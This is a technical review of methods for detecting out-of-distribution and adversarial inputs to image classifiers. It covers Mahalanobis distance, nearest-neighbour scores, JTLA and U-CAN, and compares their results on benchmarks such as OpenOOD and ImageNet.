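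Across twelve pairs drawn from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA, EigenScore averaged an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.817 for DDPM-OOD, 0.784 for DiffPath, 0.771 for LMD and 0.584 for the diffusion model's own likelihood. The largest gain came on a near OOD task, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other classes. EigenScore reached 0.884 on this task and DDPM-OOD 0.618. When the two datasets were swapped, EigenScore fell to 0.652. It scored lower than DDPM-OOD when SVHN's house numbers were the anomalies. For example, with CIFAR-100 as the normal data, EigenScore scored 0.683 and DDPM-OOD 0.870. EigenScore's number of noise levels and averaging method were chosen using a validation set.

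Shoushtari and colleagues show that, on OOD inputs, a denoiser trained on normal data does no better than one trained on those inputs. They argue from this that its errors must be larger on OOD inputs than on normal ones, but that does not follow, because a smooth OOD image may be easy for any denoiser. The Diffusion Transformer's success with textures is an example. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) accept in *DUO* that a model may reconstruct OOD inputs as well as normal ones or better. Their detector therefore combines reconstruction error with a measure of how sensitive the model's intermediate features are to changes in the input. It improves the average AUROC by about 6 points over the strongest earlier methods.

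### Density in a learned feature space

Another remedy is to change the coordinates deliberately, by replacing pixels with features from a network trained to recognise objects. Such a network turns an image into a few hundred or thousand features that depend more on content than on individual pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows detect OOD images better when trained on these features than on raw images. In terms of Järve and colleagues' theorem, a designer who uses these features is assuming that anomalies are spread more evenly over feature space than over pixel space.

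Järve and colleagues tested the idea with a diffusion model trained on the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 classifier. One score was the full log-density of an image's features, and the other was the log-density of only the point those features reach when the model maps them to noise. The second score resembles the latent term that Nalisnick and colleagues found to rank house numbers correctly. The table below shows results on the OpenOOD benchmark, and its last column gives the best AUROC among six established detectors that use the same classifier.

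| Normal data and type of OOD input | Full density | Endpoint density | Best established detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 0.873 | 0.894 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 0.917 | 0.925 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 0.762 | 0.759 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.829 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 0.522 | 0.591 | 0.837 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 0.638 | 0.711 | 0.939 |

On CIFAR-10, the density scores come within about three points of the best detectors, and the full density detects house numbers with an AUROC of 0.933, so they cause no inversion. On ImageNet-200, however, the full density's near-OOD result is barely above chance. Moving to features has fixed the best-known failure of density scores, but they are still unreliable on larger problems.

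Modeling the density of features instead of pixels also makes the detector more dependent on the classifier. A pixel-density model can in principle respond to any visible difference, but a feature-density model can use only the information that the features retain. Training a network to separate cats from dogs doesn't require it to encode what separates dogs from foxes. If the network maps dogs and foxes to the same features, even a perfect density model of those features will accept a fox as in-distribution.

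## How does a representation-based detector work?

A representation-based detector passes an input through a neural network, usually the classifier itself, and scores how unusual the network's internal activations are.

Each layer of a network takes the previous layer's output and computes a new list of numbers from it. This list is the layer's representation of the input, and the numbers in it are called features. Raghuram and colleagues used a classifier for CIFAR-10, ResNet-34, that turns the 3,072 numbers of an image into 65,536 features at its first layer and 512 at its last hidden layer. That last hidden layer is called the penultimate layer. The classifier computes the raw score of each class as a weighted sum of the penultimate features f plus a constant:

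z_c = w_c · f + b_c.

Such a classifier can separate cats from dogs only if their features lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary. Training therefore pushes the earlier layers to give cats similar features despite differences in pose, fur and lighting. Moving a cat a few pixels to the left can change nearly every pixel value, but it should change the penultimate features much less. The distance between two images' features can thus reflect differences in content better than the distance between their pixels.

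### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest way to use features is to average them for each class and measure how far a new input lies from the nearest average. Ordinary Euclidean distance treats every direction alike, even though normal inputs may vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring distance relative to the spread of the normal data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced it as a score for neural classifiers. Fitting the detector takes three steps:

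1. Run the labelled training images through the classifier and record their features.
2. Average the features of each class c to get its mean, μ_c.
3. Subtract from each image's features the mean of its class, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from all the differences.

The squared distance of a new input with features f from class c is then

d_c² = (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c),

and the anomaly score is the smallest of these values over all classes.

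Suppose there are only two features, which are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 0.25. A point 2 units from the class mean along the first axis has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2²/4 = 1, while a point 2 units away along the second axis has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2²/0.25 = 16. Both points are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but the first is 1 standard deviation away and the second is 4.

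Lee and colleagues justified the method by a link between Gaussians and softmax. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, the log-density of f under class c is a constant minus d_c²/2. For equally common classes, Bayes' rule then gives

P(cat) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d_dog² − d_cat²)/2)).

The squared terms in f cancel in the difference, leaving a linear function of the features, just as in a softmax classifier. The class probabilities therefore depend only on the difference between the squared distances. The classifier assigns a 99.3% probability of cat to an input with squared distances of 2 from cats and 12 from dogs, and the same probability to an input with squared distances of 400 and 410. The Mahalanobis score separates the two inputs because it uses the squared distance to the nearest class, which is 2 for the first input and 400 for the second.

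A softmax classifier can be accurate on features that are not Gaussian, so its accuracy does not show that the features are Gaussian. As evidence for the Gaussian model, Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean and found about the same accuracy as softmax. This suggests the means are well placed, but a detector also depends on how the features are distributed far from the means.

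Mahalanobis distance partly avoids the problem with coordinates that Le Lan and Dinh raise. Rescaling the features or mixing them linearly leaves the distances unchanged, because the covariance matrix changes to compensate. A nonlinear change of features can still alter the ranking of inputs.

Lee and colleagues tested the score on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as the anomalies and a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The plain score detected 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for the highest softmax probability. Changing each pixel slightly to bring the input closer to its nearest class before scoring it raised the detection rate to 92.3%. When they also replaced the single-layer score with a weighted sum of Mahalanobis scores from several layers, the detector found 96.4%.

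The full method was not strictly unsupervised, because Lee and colleagues chose the layer weights and the size of the pixel change using 1,000 normal images and 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset that they tested on. When they tuned on adversarial images instead, the detection rate for house numbers fell from 96.4% to 75.8%, and from 91.9% to 41.9% on a CIFAR-100 classifier. This tuning still used example anomalies, and only the plain score, with a detection rate of 54.5%, needed none.

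### The length of the feature vector

Later versions of the Mahalanobis detector mostly use only the penultimate layer, so they need no layer weights. Their results vary widely between classifiers. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two classifiers trained on ImageNet, using photographs from the NINCO dataset as anomalies. People had removed any NINCO photographs that showed ImageNet classes. SwinV2-B classified 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, but its Mahalanobis detector had an FPR@95 of 58.2%. The detector for a vision transformer (ViT) with a lower accuracy of 84.5% had an FPR@95 of 31.3%.

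Müller and Hein traced the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors (their distances from the origin). If SwinV2's 1,024 features followed a Gaussian within each class, nearly all vectors in a class would have similar lengths, for the same reason that samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie in a thin shell. The lengths varied far more than that, both within classes and between them. In the transformer that worked well, they varied about as much as a Gaussian would predict.

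Classes also differed in how widely their features spread, which makes a shared covariance matrix misleading. Suppose two equally large classes have variances of 1 and 9 along some direction, so their shared variance is 5. A point 5 units from the mean of the tight class is 5 standard deviations away and almost certainly does not belong to it, but its squared distance under the shared variance is only 25/5 = 5. A point 5 units from the mean of the wide class gets the same score, even though it is an ordinary member less than 2 standard deviations away.

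On SwinV2, inputs with short feature vectors received low anomaly scores whether or not they were in-distribution. An all-black or single-colour image often produces weak activations and therefore a short vector, so the detector accepts it. SwinV2's detector failed 10 of 17 tests with simple artificial images, where failing meant accepting at least 10% of the images.

Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance matrix and the distances, so that only the vector's direction matters. After this change, SwinV2 passed all 17 tests, and its FPR@95 on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five OOD datasets, the average FPR@95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Detection got worse for three of the classifiers, including two transformers whose vector lengths weren't a problem before normalization.

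### Distance to the nearest neighbours

A detector can avoid assuming that features are Gaussian by comparing an input's features with those of individual training images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming et al., 2022) describes a detector that stores the normalized penultimate-layer features of the training set. The anomaly score of a new input is the distance from its normalized features to the k-th closest stored vector. The detector itself needs no class labels, although the classifier that supplies the features was trained on them.

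The score is a rough estimate of density. If the k-th neighbour lies at distance r, then k of the n stored vectors lie within r of the input, so the density there is about k/n divided by the volume of that region. A larger r therefore means a lower density. Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding r matches the best possible rule for this estimated density if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the low-density parts of feature space. This assumption is close to the one Järve and colleagues used to justify density scores. It may be more plausible for features than for pixels, but an operator cannot check it from normal data.

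Normalization matters even more here than for Mahalanobis distance. It lowered FPR@95 by 61 percentage points on an ImageNet classifier. Sun and colleagues found that in-distribution inputs had longer feature vectors than OOD inputs, and two long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Müller and Hein report that this difference does not hold for classifiers in general, so length alone would be an unreliable anomaly score.

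On a CIFAR-10 classifier, nearest neighbours had an average FPR@95 of 29.2% over five OOD datasets, against 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance, although Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five. Mahalanobis distance accepted only 9% of house numbers, compared with 28% for nearest neighbours, but 84% of the scene images in Places365, compared with 48%.

Müller and Hein found the opposite order on average over 44 classifiers. Nearest neighbours had an FPR@95 of 48.9%, worse than Mahalanobis distance both before normalization (42.5%) and after it (34.9%). The two papers used different classifiers and OOD datasets, so neither result shows which method is better in general. Results for one ResNet-50 in the later study suggest that normalization can account for much of an apparent advantage. Its FPR@95 was 47.0% with nearest neighbours and 95.5% with Mahalanobis distance, but normalizing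 the features lowered the Mahalanobis figure to 44.5%.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to restore the original. A designer can train one on the features of normal images, so that it learns the patterns that those features usually follow. If E compresses and D restores, the anomaly score is the reconstruction error

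‖f − D(E(f))‖².

Features that break the usual patterns should be harder for the autoencoder to restore. The compression has to be tight enough that it must rely on those patterns, because an autoencoder that can copy its input will restore anomalies too.

When E and D are linear, the best autoencoder is equivalent to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Suppose two features are almost always equal in normal images. PCA would keep the direction (1, 1) and drop the direction (1, −1). It would reconstruct the point (3, 1) as (2, 2), with a squared error of 1² + 1² = 2. It would reconstruct (100, 100) perfectly, even if no normal image has features that large. Reconstruction error can therefore miss an input whose features are extreme but follow the usual pattern.

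Mahalanobis distance around a single mean can also be written in terms of the principal directions, by squaring the input's displacement along each one, dividing by the variance in that direction, and adding up the results. Reconstruction error ignores the directions with the largest variance and gives equal weight to the rest. ViM combines the size of the displacement in those remaining directions with the classifier's raw scores. In Müller and Hein's comparison, it was the best competing detector that did not use Mahalanobis distance, with an average FPR@95 of 41.9%.

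How well reconstruction works seems to depend on the network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) ranked many detectors on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and on fine-tuned transformers. Scores based on reconstruction or leftover features did best on the transformers. On the convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best for near OOD inputs, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive for farther ones.

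### JTLA: testing every layer

The detectors described so far can work from a single layer. JTLA, which Raghuram and colleagues proposed in 2021, looks for anomalies across layers. It was designed to detect both adversarial and OOD inputs, and it needs a set of labelled normal images that the classifier was not trained on.

At each layer, JTLA finds the k images in the reference set whose representations are closest to the input's, and counts how many belong to each class. The only setting to choose is k. JTLA uses n^0.4, rounded up, where n is the number of reference images, so k is 37 for 8,000 images.

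**Comparing with the predicted class.** JTLA knows what neighbours to expect for each label. Suppose that, at some layer, images that the classifier labels "dog" have 90% dogs and 10% cats among their neighbours. JTLA measures the deviation from these shares with the statistic

T = Σ k_i log(k_i / (k π_i)),

where k_i is the number of neighbours from class i and π_i is the expected share. With k = 10 for simplicity, an input with 9 dogs and 1 cat among its neighbours has T = 0. If the altered cat has 3 dogs and 7 cats, then T = 3 log(3/9) + 7 log(7/1) ≈ 10.3, so its neighbours are very unusual for an image labelled "dog".

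An adversarial input usually starts as an ordinary image of a class other than the predicted one, and may still resemble that class inside the network. JTLA therefore repeats the calculation for every candidate true class. If the neighbours of real cats at this layer are 80% cats and 20% dogs, the altered image's statistic for "cat" is only 7 log(7/8) + 3 log(3/2) ≈ 0.3.

A statistic of 10 may be extreme at one layer and common at another. To put the layers on a common scale, JTLA converts each statistic to a p-value, which is the share of reference images of the relevant class whose statistic is at least as high. In the example, the p-value might be 0.002 for "dog" and 0.6 for "cat".

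The main version combines the layers' p-values with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. Fisher's method assumes independent tests, but each layer computes its output from the layer before. If the same weak evidence gives six layers a p-value of 0.1 each, the product is one in a million. The combined value is therefore not a true p-value, though it can still be used to rank inputs. Another version treats the statistics from all the layers as one vector and measures how far it lies from the vectors of normal images.

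**Scoring.** Let q_c be the combined value for class c. For adversarial inputs the anomaly score is

log(largest q_c among the other classes / q for the predicted class).

If the example had only one layer, the altered cat would score log(0.6/0.002) ≈ 5.7. An ordinary dog would have a high value for "dog" and a low one for "cat", so its score would be well below zero. Raghuram and colleagues expect a natural image that the classifier mislabels to score in between, because it should look fairly typical of both classes. For OOD inputs, which have no original class, they use −log q for the predicted class alone.

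JTLA flags inputs whose score exceeds a threshold chosen to give the desired false-alarm rate on normal images. The paper's formula estimates this rate on the same images that supply the neighbours, so an operator who wants the conformal guarantee should estimate it on separate images.

An operator must decide in advance which kind of anomaly to look for, since JTLA has one score for adversarial inputs and another for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Raghuram and colleagues tested only one kind of wrong choice, using the OOD score on adversarial images. With Fisher's method, this lowered average precision modestly, by between 0.004 and 0.030. Average precision summarises the share of flags that are correct as the detection rate increases, and 1 is perfect.

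The experiments tested three standard attacks, Carlini-Wagner, FGSM and PGD, on classifiers for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. FGSM changes every pixel by one small step in the direction that raises the classifier's error, and PGD takes many such steps within a fixed limit. On CIFAR-10, JTLA reached an average precision of 0.771 against PGD, with pixel changes of at most 1/255 of the brightness range, and 0.966 against Carlini-Wagner. On SVHN, it reached 0.738 and 0.963, respectively. Average precision depends on the share of adversarial images in the test, so these values are not comparable with an AUROC.

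Raghuram and colleagues compared JTLA with five other detectors. Two, Lee and colleagues' full Mahalanobis method and LID, learned from example attacks. LID estimates how many dimensions the data occupy around an input. The other three were unsupervised. Odds adds noise to the input and tracks how the class scores change, Deep k-NN checks whether an input's neighbours support the predicted label, and Trust Score compares distances to the different classes. JTLA did best in most adversarial tests, but Odds beat it in some, including several on MNIST.

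The OOD tests gave letters to a classifier trained on MNIST digits, and house numbers and CIFAR-100 images to one trained on CIFAR-10. JTLA beat Deep k-NN and Trust Score in all cases but did not match the Mahalanobis method, which had been trained on outliers from other classes of the same OOD datasets.

They also built an attack on JTLA that alters an image so that its neighbours at every layer come from the wrong class. JTLA still outperformed most of its rivals, but on MNIST the version using Fisher's method got markedly worse as the alterations grew. The attack targeted the neighbour counts rather than JTLA's final score, so an attack on the score itself might have succeeded more often.

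### Auxiliary networks trained without attacks

JTLA uses the outputs of the classifier's layers as they are. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) presents U-CAN, which instead trains small auxiliary networks to make those outputs more useful for detection. It attaches one to each of 12 to 16 layers and leaves the classifier unchanged. Each auxiliary network condenses its layer's output into a few hundred features, normalizes them and compares their direction with a learned centre for each class.

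The auxiliary networks train on normal, labelled images with ArcFace, a loss developed for face recognition. ArcFace adds a margin to the angle between an image and the centre of its own class before comparing it with the angles to the other class centres. With a margin of 30°, a cat image 50° from the cat centre and 70° from the dog centre would still count as wrong, because 50° + 30° is more than 70°. Training therefore keeps pulling images towards their own centres until the classes form tight, well-separated groups. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that a small adversarial change then produces a more visible shift.

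U-CAN discards the earliest layers, where the classes separate poorly, and passes the new features from the rest to an existing detector, which produces the anomaly score. Mizrahi and colleagues used Deep k-NN and Deep Neural Rejection (DNR), which trains extra classifiers on several layers and rejects inputs that those classifiers do not recognise. They compared these with Feature Squeezing, which simplifies an image, for example by reducing its colour depth, and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

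The table gives F1 scores averaged over three datasets and three classifiers, for attacks that changed pixel values by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct. AutoAttack combines several strong attacks.

| Detector | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Squeezing | 84.4 | 90.9 | 70.5 | 69.0 |
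| Deep k-NN | 72.8 | 86.4 | 80.7 | 78.7 |
| DNR | 68.9 | 78.3 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| U-CAN with Deep k-NN | 76.9 | 91.7 | 86.6 | 83.6 |
| U-CAN with DNR | 79.7 | 95.1 | 88.3 | 85.8 |

U-CAN raised both detectors' average F1 scores against every attack, but many of DNR's individual scores were within a point of 66.7, which is what a detector would get by flagging everything if half the test images were adversarial. In other cases, DNR did better without U-CAN. For example, on a six-class subset of ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier, DNR's score against AutoAttack was 99.4 without U-CAN and 92.6 with it. The auxiliary networks made DNR more consistent across classifiers but lowered some of its best scores.

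Mizrahi and colleagues also picked the threshold with the highest F1 score separately for each attack, dataset and classifier. An operator without adversarial examples could not do this, so F1 scores in practice would probably be lower. The attacks were all static, so the experiments don't show how well U-CAN would perform against an attacker who knows about the auxiliary networks.

### Which layers to use

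Early layers keep more detail about colours, edges and textures, while late layers mostly keep features that distinguish the classes. An adversarial change to a cat photograph is barely visible in the image but must eventually produce features that the classifier labels "dog". In intermediate layers, the representation may look partly like a cat and partly like a dog, and a detector that uses only the final layer may miss this mixture.

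Raghuram and colleagues tested this by running JTLA on the final layer of class scores alone. The table shows average precision.

| Data and attack | All layers | Final layer only |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, PGD | 0.738 | 0.635 |
| SVHN, Carlini-Wagner | 0.963 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.771 | 0.740 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0.966 | 0.966 |

The extra layers helped in three cases and made no difference in the fourth. Raghuram and colleagues point out that the Carlini-Wagner attack works directly on the class scores, which may be why the final layer alone was enough on CIFAR-10. Adding tests for pairs of layers did not clearly help.

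Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier often gave a better Mahalanobis score than the last layer, both for some OOD datasets and for adversarial images made with DeepFool. The best layer varied with the anomaly, so they learned the layer weights from examples. Without such examples, the designer of an unsupervised detector has to choose the layers in advance or combine their scores by a rule such as Fisher's method.

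### Which network to use

How a network is trained also affects its features. Sun and colleagues compared ordinary training with supervised contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes different classes apart. Contrastive training reduced the FPR@95 of the nearest-neighbour detector from 29.2% to 11.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 54.7% to 38.5% on ImageNet. The contrastive networks were also more accurate classifiers.

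Self-supervised training does not use class labels. A network may, for example, learn to match two altered versions of the same photograph or to predict hidden parts of an image. Because this training does not target particular classes, the network is less likely to discard the differences between a dog and a fox. CLIP and SigLIP learn in a related way, by matching images with their captions.

Müller and Hein's comparison includes several networks pretrained on large datasets and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. With Mahalanobis++, pretraining on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 categories, lowered the average FPR@95 from 44.6% to 24.3% for ConvNeXt-B and from 40.1% to 26.7% for SwinV2-B. The largest CLIP model had an FPR@95 of 22.0% and the SigLIP model 24.5%. The lowest figure, 17.7%, came from EVA-02, a large pretrained transformer that was also the most accurate classifier.

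Part of this improvement may arise because the 21,000 pretraining categories probably included many of the objects used as anomalies in the tests. The features would then have been learned partly from these objects, even though the final classifier was not trained to recognize them. An operator benefits whatever the cause, but the results may not hold for objects that were also missing from the pretraining data. Because all these networks were fine-tuned with ImageNet labels, the comparison does not show how well purely self-supervised features would do.

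The features can come from a separate pretrained network instead of the classifier, so the detector is not limited by what the classifier's own features fail to distinguish. However, the detector then has no information about what happens inside the classifier. If a cat image is altered to make the classifier label it "dog", the separate network might still give it the features of an ordinary cat. The detector would then flag the image only if it also compared the classifier's label with the labels of the image's nearest neighbours in feature space.

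A designer needs a way to choose among the many combinations of network and score without example anomalies. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier propose choosing based on the geometry of the classifier's features on its training data. In a well-trained classifier, the features of each class tend to bunch tightly around their mean, and the means spread out evenly, a pattern known as neural collapse. They found that scores based on class means and boundaries did better when the collapse was stronger.

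They then trained a simple model to recommend a shortlist of detectors from eight measurements of this geometry. The model was trained on one type of convolutional network, VGG-13, and tested on another, ResNet-18. The best detector on the shortlist came much closer to the best one available than any single fixed choice did, cutting the average shortfall by 55 to 80%. This comparison favours the shortlist because it counts only the best detector on it, and an operator would still have to pick one.

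### What each detector needs

All these detectors need a network's internal features, so an operator who receives only labels from a remote classifier would have to run a separate network to get them.

| Detector | Class labels to fit the detector | Layers read | What it stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Yes | Usually one | Class means and a covariance matrix |
| Nearest neighbours | No | Usually one | Features of training images |
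| PCA or autoencoder | No | Usually one | A projection or a small network |
| JTLA | Yes | Several | Reference features for each layer |
| U-CAN | Yes | Several | Auxiliary networks, plus whatever the chosen detector needs |

For an ImageNet classifier with 2,048 penultimate features and 1,000 classes, the Mahalanobis means and covariance matrix take up about 25 megabytes at four bytes per number. The features of all 1.28 million training images take up about 10.5 gigabytes. Sun and colleagues found that features from a random 1% of the images, about 105 megabytes, worked about as well, with an FPR@95 of 54.3% compared with 54.7% for the full set.

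In their tests, the classifier alone took about 7 milliseconds per image. Searching the full set of features raised this to 10.3 milliseconds, and searching the 1% sample added no measurable time. Mahalanobis distance took 35.8 milliseconds, probably because of how it was implemented. The method needs only a single linear transformation of the features, followed by ordinary distances to 1,000 class means, far fewer than the number of stored images.

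JTLA searches for neighbours at every layer. To keep this manageable, it first compresses the representations, for example from 65,536 numbers to 330 at the first layer of the CIFAR-10 classifier, and uses an approximate search. Fitting and testing JTLA on one split of the CIFAR-10 data took 2.7 minutes, compared with 12 minutes for Deep k-NN, 15 for the full Mahalanobis method and 143 for Odds. Most of U-CAN's computation happens before deployment. Its auxiliary networks trained for up to 1,500 passes through the data, and Mizrahi and colleagues list the slow training as a limitation.

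## How well do detectors catch ordinary out-of-distribution inputs?

When nobody is trying to deceive the classifier, detection depends mainly on how closely the unfamiliar inputs resemble the known classes. With a strong ImageNet classifier, the best detectors, set to flag 5% of normal images, miss about 1% of plants outside the ImageNet classes but about 65% of objects that people had mistaken for ImageNet classes.

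### How researchers build a benchmark

A benchmark pairs one normal dataset with several OOD datasets and measures how well a detector separates them. *OpenOOD v1.5* uses CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet or ImageNet-200 as the normal dataset. For CIFAR-10, the near OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show objects, such as bottles and apples. The far OOD images show handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. *OpenOOD v1.5* removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scene images because they overlapped with the known classes.

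ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that it is hard to say which other objects are near them. The ImageNet benchmark therefore groups its OOD sets by how badly existing detectors did on them, with the harder sets labeled near and the easier ones far. The near sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 images. The far sets are iNaturalist plants, close-ups of textures, and OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs. Detectors score low on the near sets partly because the sets were grouped this way.

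Many detectors have settings that must be tuned, and some early papers tuned them on the test images. OpenOOD supplies separate OOD images for tuning, from classes that do not appear in the OOD test images.

An image's source is an imperfect guide to whether it is OOD. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a scene classifier that labels an ImageNet photograph of an alp "mountain". The label is acceptable, but a benchmark that treats all of ImageNet as OOD counts the detector as wrong for accepting the image. Such overlaps can inflate the error substantially. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven OOD sets that contain some ImageNet objects. The best detector for each set missed an average of 22.6% of images. On a pooled sample from the same sets, after people had removed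 the ImageNet objects, the best detector missed 12.2%.

### Current scores

Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L, the large pretrained transformer that also did best in Müller and Hein's comparison. The table gives the best result on each OOD set. FPR@95 is the share of OOD images missed at a 5% false-alarm rate. The detector with the best AUROC did not always have the best FPR@95.

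| OOD set | OpenOOD group | Best FPR@95 | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | Far | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| Textures | Far | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| NINCO | Near | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| SSB-hard | Near | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| ImageNet-OOD | Not included | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Not included | 65.0% | 0.842 |

An operator could not count on these figures, because the researchers used the OOD images to identify the best detector for each dataset. By FPR@95, ViM was best on iNaturalist and SSB-hard, and Mahalanobis++ was best on OpenImage-O, Textures and NINCO. NECO, which measures how much of a feature vector lies along the main directions of the normal data, was best on ImageNet-OOD. The near and far labels also do not match how difficult the datasets are for this classifier, since the best detector missed more images from Textures, which is labelled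 far, than from NINCO, which is labelled near.

Results are worse on more typical classifiers. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, averaged the results of 11 detectors over 11 ImageNet classifiers. Their own score, VarRatio, did best:

log(min d_c²) − log(Var d_c²),

where d_c is the Mahalanobis distance to class c after normalizing the features, and the variance is taken over the classes. The score is high for an input that is far from its nearest class and about equally far from all the others. At 5% false alarms it missed 60.4% of near and 29.5% of far OOD images, compared with 64.0% and 34.4% for Mahalanobis++. On CIFAR-100, using six smaller networks, even the best detectors missed about 78% of near and 69% of far images.

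Models trained on images and captions do very well on some far sets. *TINS* (2026), which builds on CLIP, reports an AUROC of 0.999 on iNaturalist but only 0.814 on SSB-hard. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, its FPR@95 is 33.4% on near sets and 2.9% on far sets, compared with 62.5% and 20.0% for the earlier detector InterNeg.

### Objects that people mistook for a known class

The hardest set in the table comes from ImageNet's own validation images. Other researchers had relabelled all 50,000 and left 2,597 without an ImageNet class. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two annotators examine each of these using a machine-written description, a reverse image search and pictures of similar ImageNet classes. A third joined when the two disagreed. The annotators concluded that 655 images clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled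 an electric ray.

People had already mistaken these objects for known classes, so the set is hard by design. The images also went through the same collection process as the normal ones, so differences in photographic style are of little use to a detector. Across eight ImageNet classifiers and 21 detectors, the lowest FPR@95 was 64.4%. With 655 images, the sampling error is up to about ±4 points.

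Networks such as CLIP and SigLIP can also compare an image with the names of things outside the known classes. A detector called NegLabel computes

s = A / (A + B),

where A adds up the image's similarities to the names of the known classes and B adds up its similarities to a list of other names. It flags images with a low s. With names from WordNet, a large English lexicon, the average FPR@95 over eight such networks was 74.6%. The researchers then asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, and the average fell to 58.6%. When they supplied the true names of the OOD objects, it fell to 13.8%, and to 6.0% for the best network. These networks can therefore distinguish most of the objects, but the detector has to be told what to look for.

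### How much do the features reveal?

A detector can fail because the classifier's features do not distinguish OOD inputs from normal ones, or because the detector's score makes poor use of features that do. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tries to measure these two causes separately. It uses the penultimate-layer features of four ImageNet classifiers on normal images and on three OOD sets (ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist). For each OOD set, it trains a linear classifier to separate the OOD features from the normal ones, then tests that classifier on held-out images from the same two sources.

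The paper calls this linear classifier an oracle because, unlike an unsupervised detector, it is trained on OOD examples. It treats the oracle's error, 1 minus its AUROC, as irreducible for any detector that uses the same features. On the harder OOD sets, the oracle could not cleanly separate OOD inputs from in-distribution ones.

To measure how much irrelevant features hurt a detector, they also used the OOD images to select feature directions for Mahalanobis distance. They ran PCA on the normal and OOD features together and kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

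Irrelevant directions can make OOD inputs much harder to detect. Suppose normal inputs follow a standard normal distribution in 1,024 directions, and OOD inputs differ only by a shift of 5 standard deviations in one of them. The shift adds 25 to the average squared distance from the mean, but the squared distance of normal inputs has a standard deviation of √2048 ≈ 45, so the AUROC is only about 0.65. It would be about 0.96 with 32 directions, including the shifted one, and above 0.999 with the shifted direction alone.

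The best directions depended on the OOD set. For one transformer, ViT-S/16, the 32 directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made Mahalanobis distance worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist. A designer who does not know which anomalies to expect therefore cannot choose the best directions in advance.

Selecting directions does not help if the features overlap. In another experiment, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could detect photographs of dogs. Its AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'.

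Larger networks reduce the overlap only slowly. With the largest network tested, a DINOv2 transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still over 5%. On every network, the best of six detectors did worse than the oracle. Combining features with class scores did not consistently help, since the class scores are computed from the same features.

### What the oracle proves

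The oracle's error is a limit only for linear scores. For example, a network might have a single feature that is near −5 for cats, near 5 for trucks and near 0 for foxes. A linear score must place the foxes between the cats and the trucks, so its AUROC is about 0.5, but the distance to the nearest class mean separates the foxes almost perfectly. Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours are nonlinear, so they could in principle beat the oracle.

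In practice, the restriction to linear scores may reduce performance only slightly. Lee and Kang also fitted scores on examples from each of the five OpenOOD sets for ImageNet and tested them on other images from the same set. A linear score had an average AUROC of 0.989, and a small neural network had 0.991. These sets do not include ImageNet-OOD, so the comparison does not show how much better a nonlinear oracle would do there.

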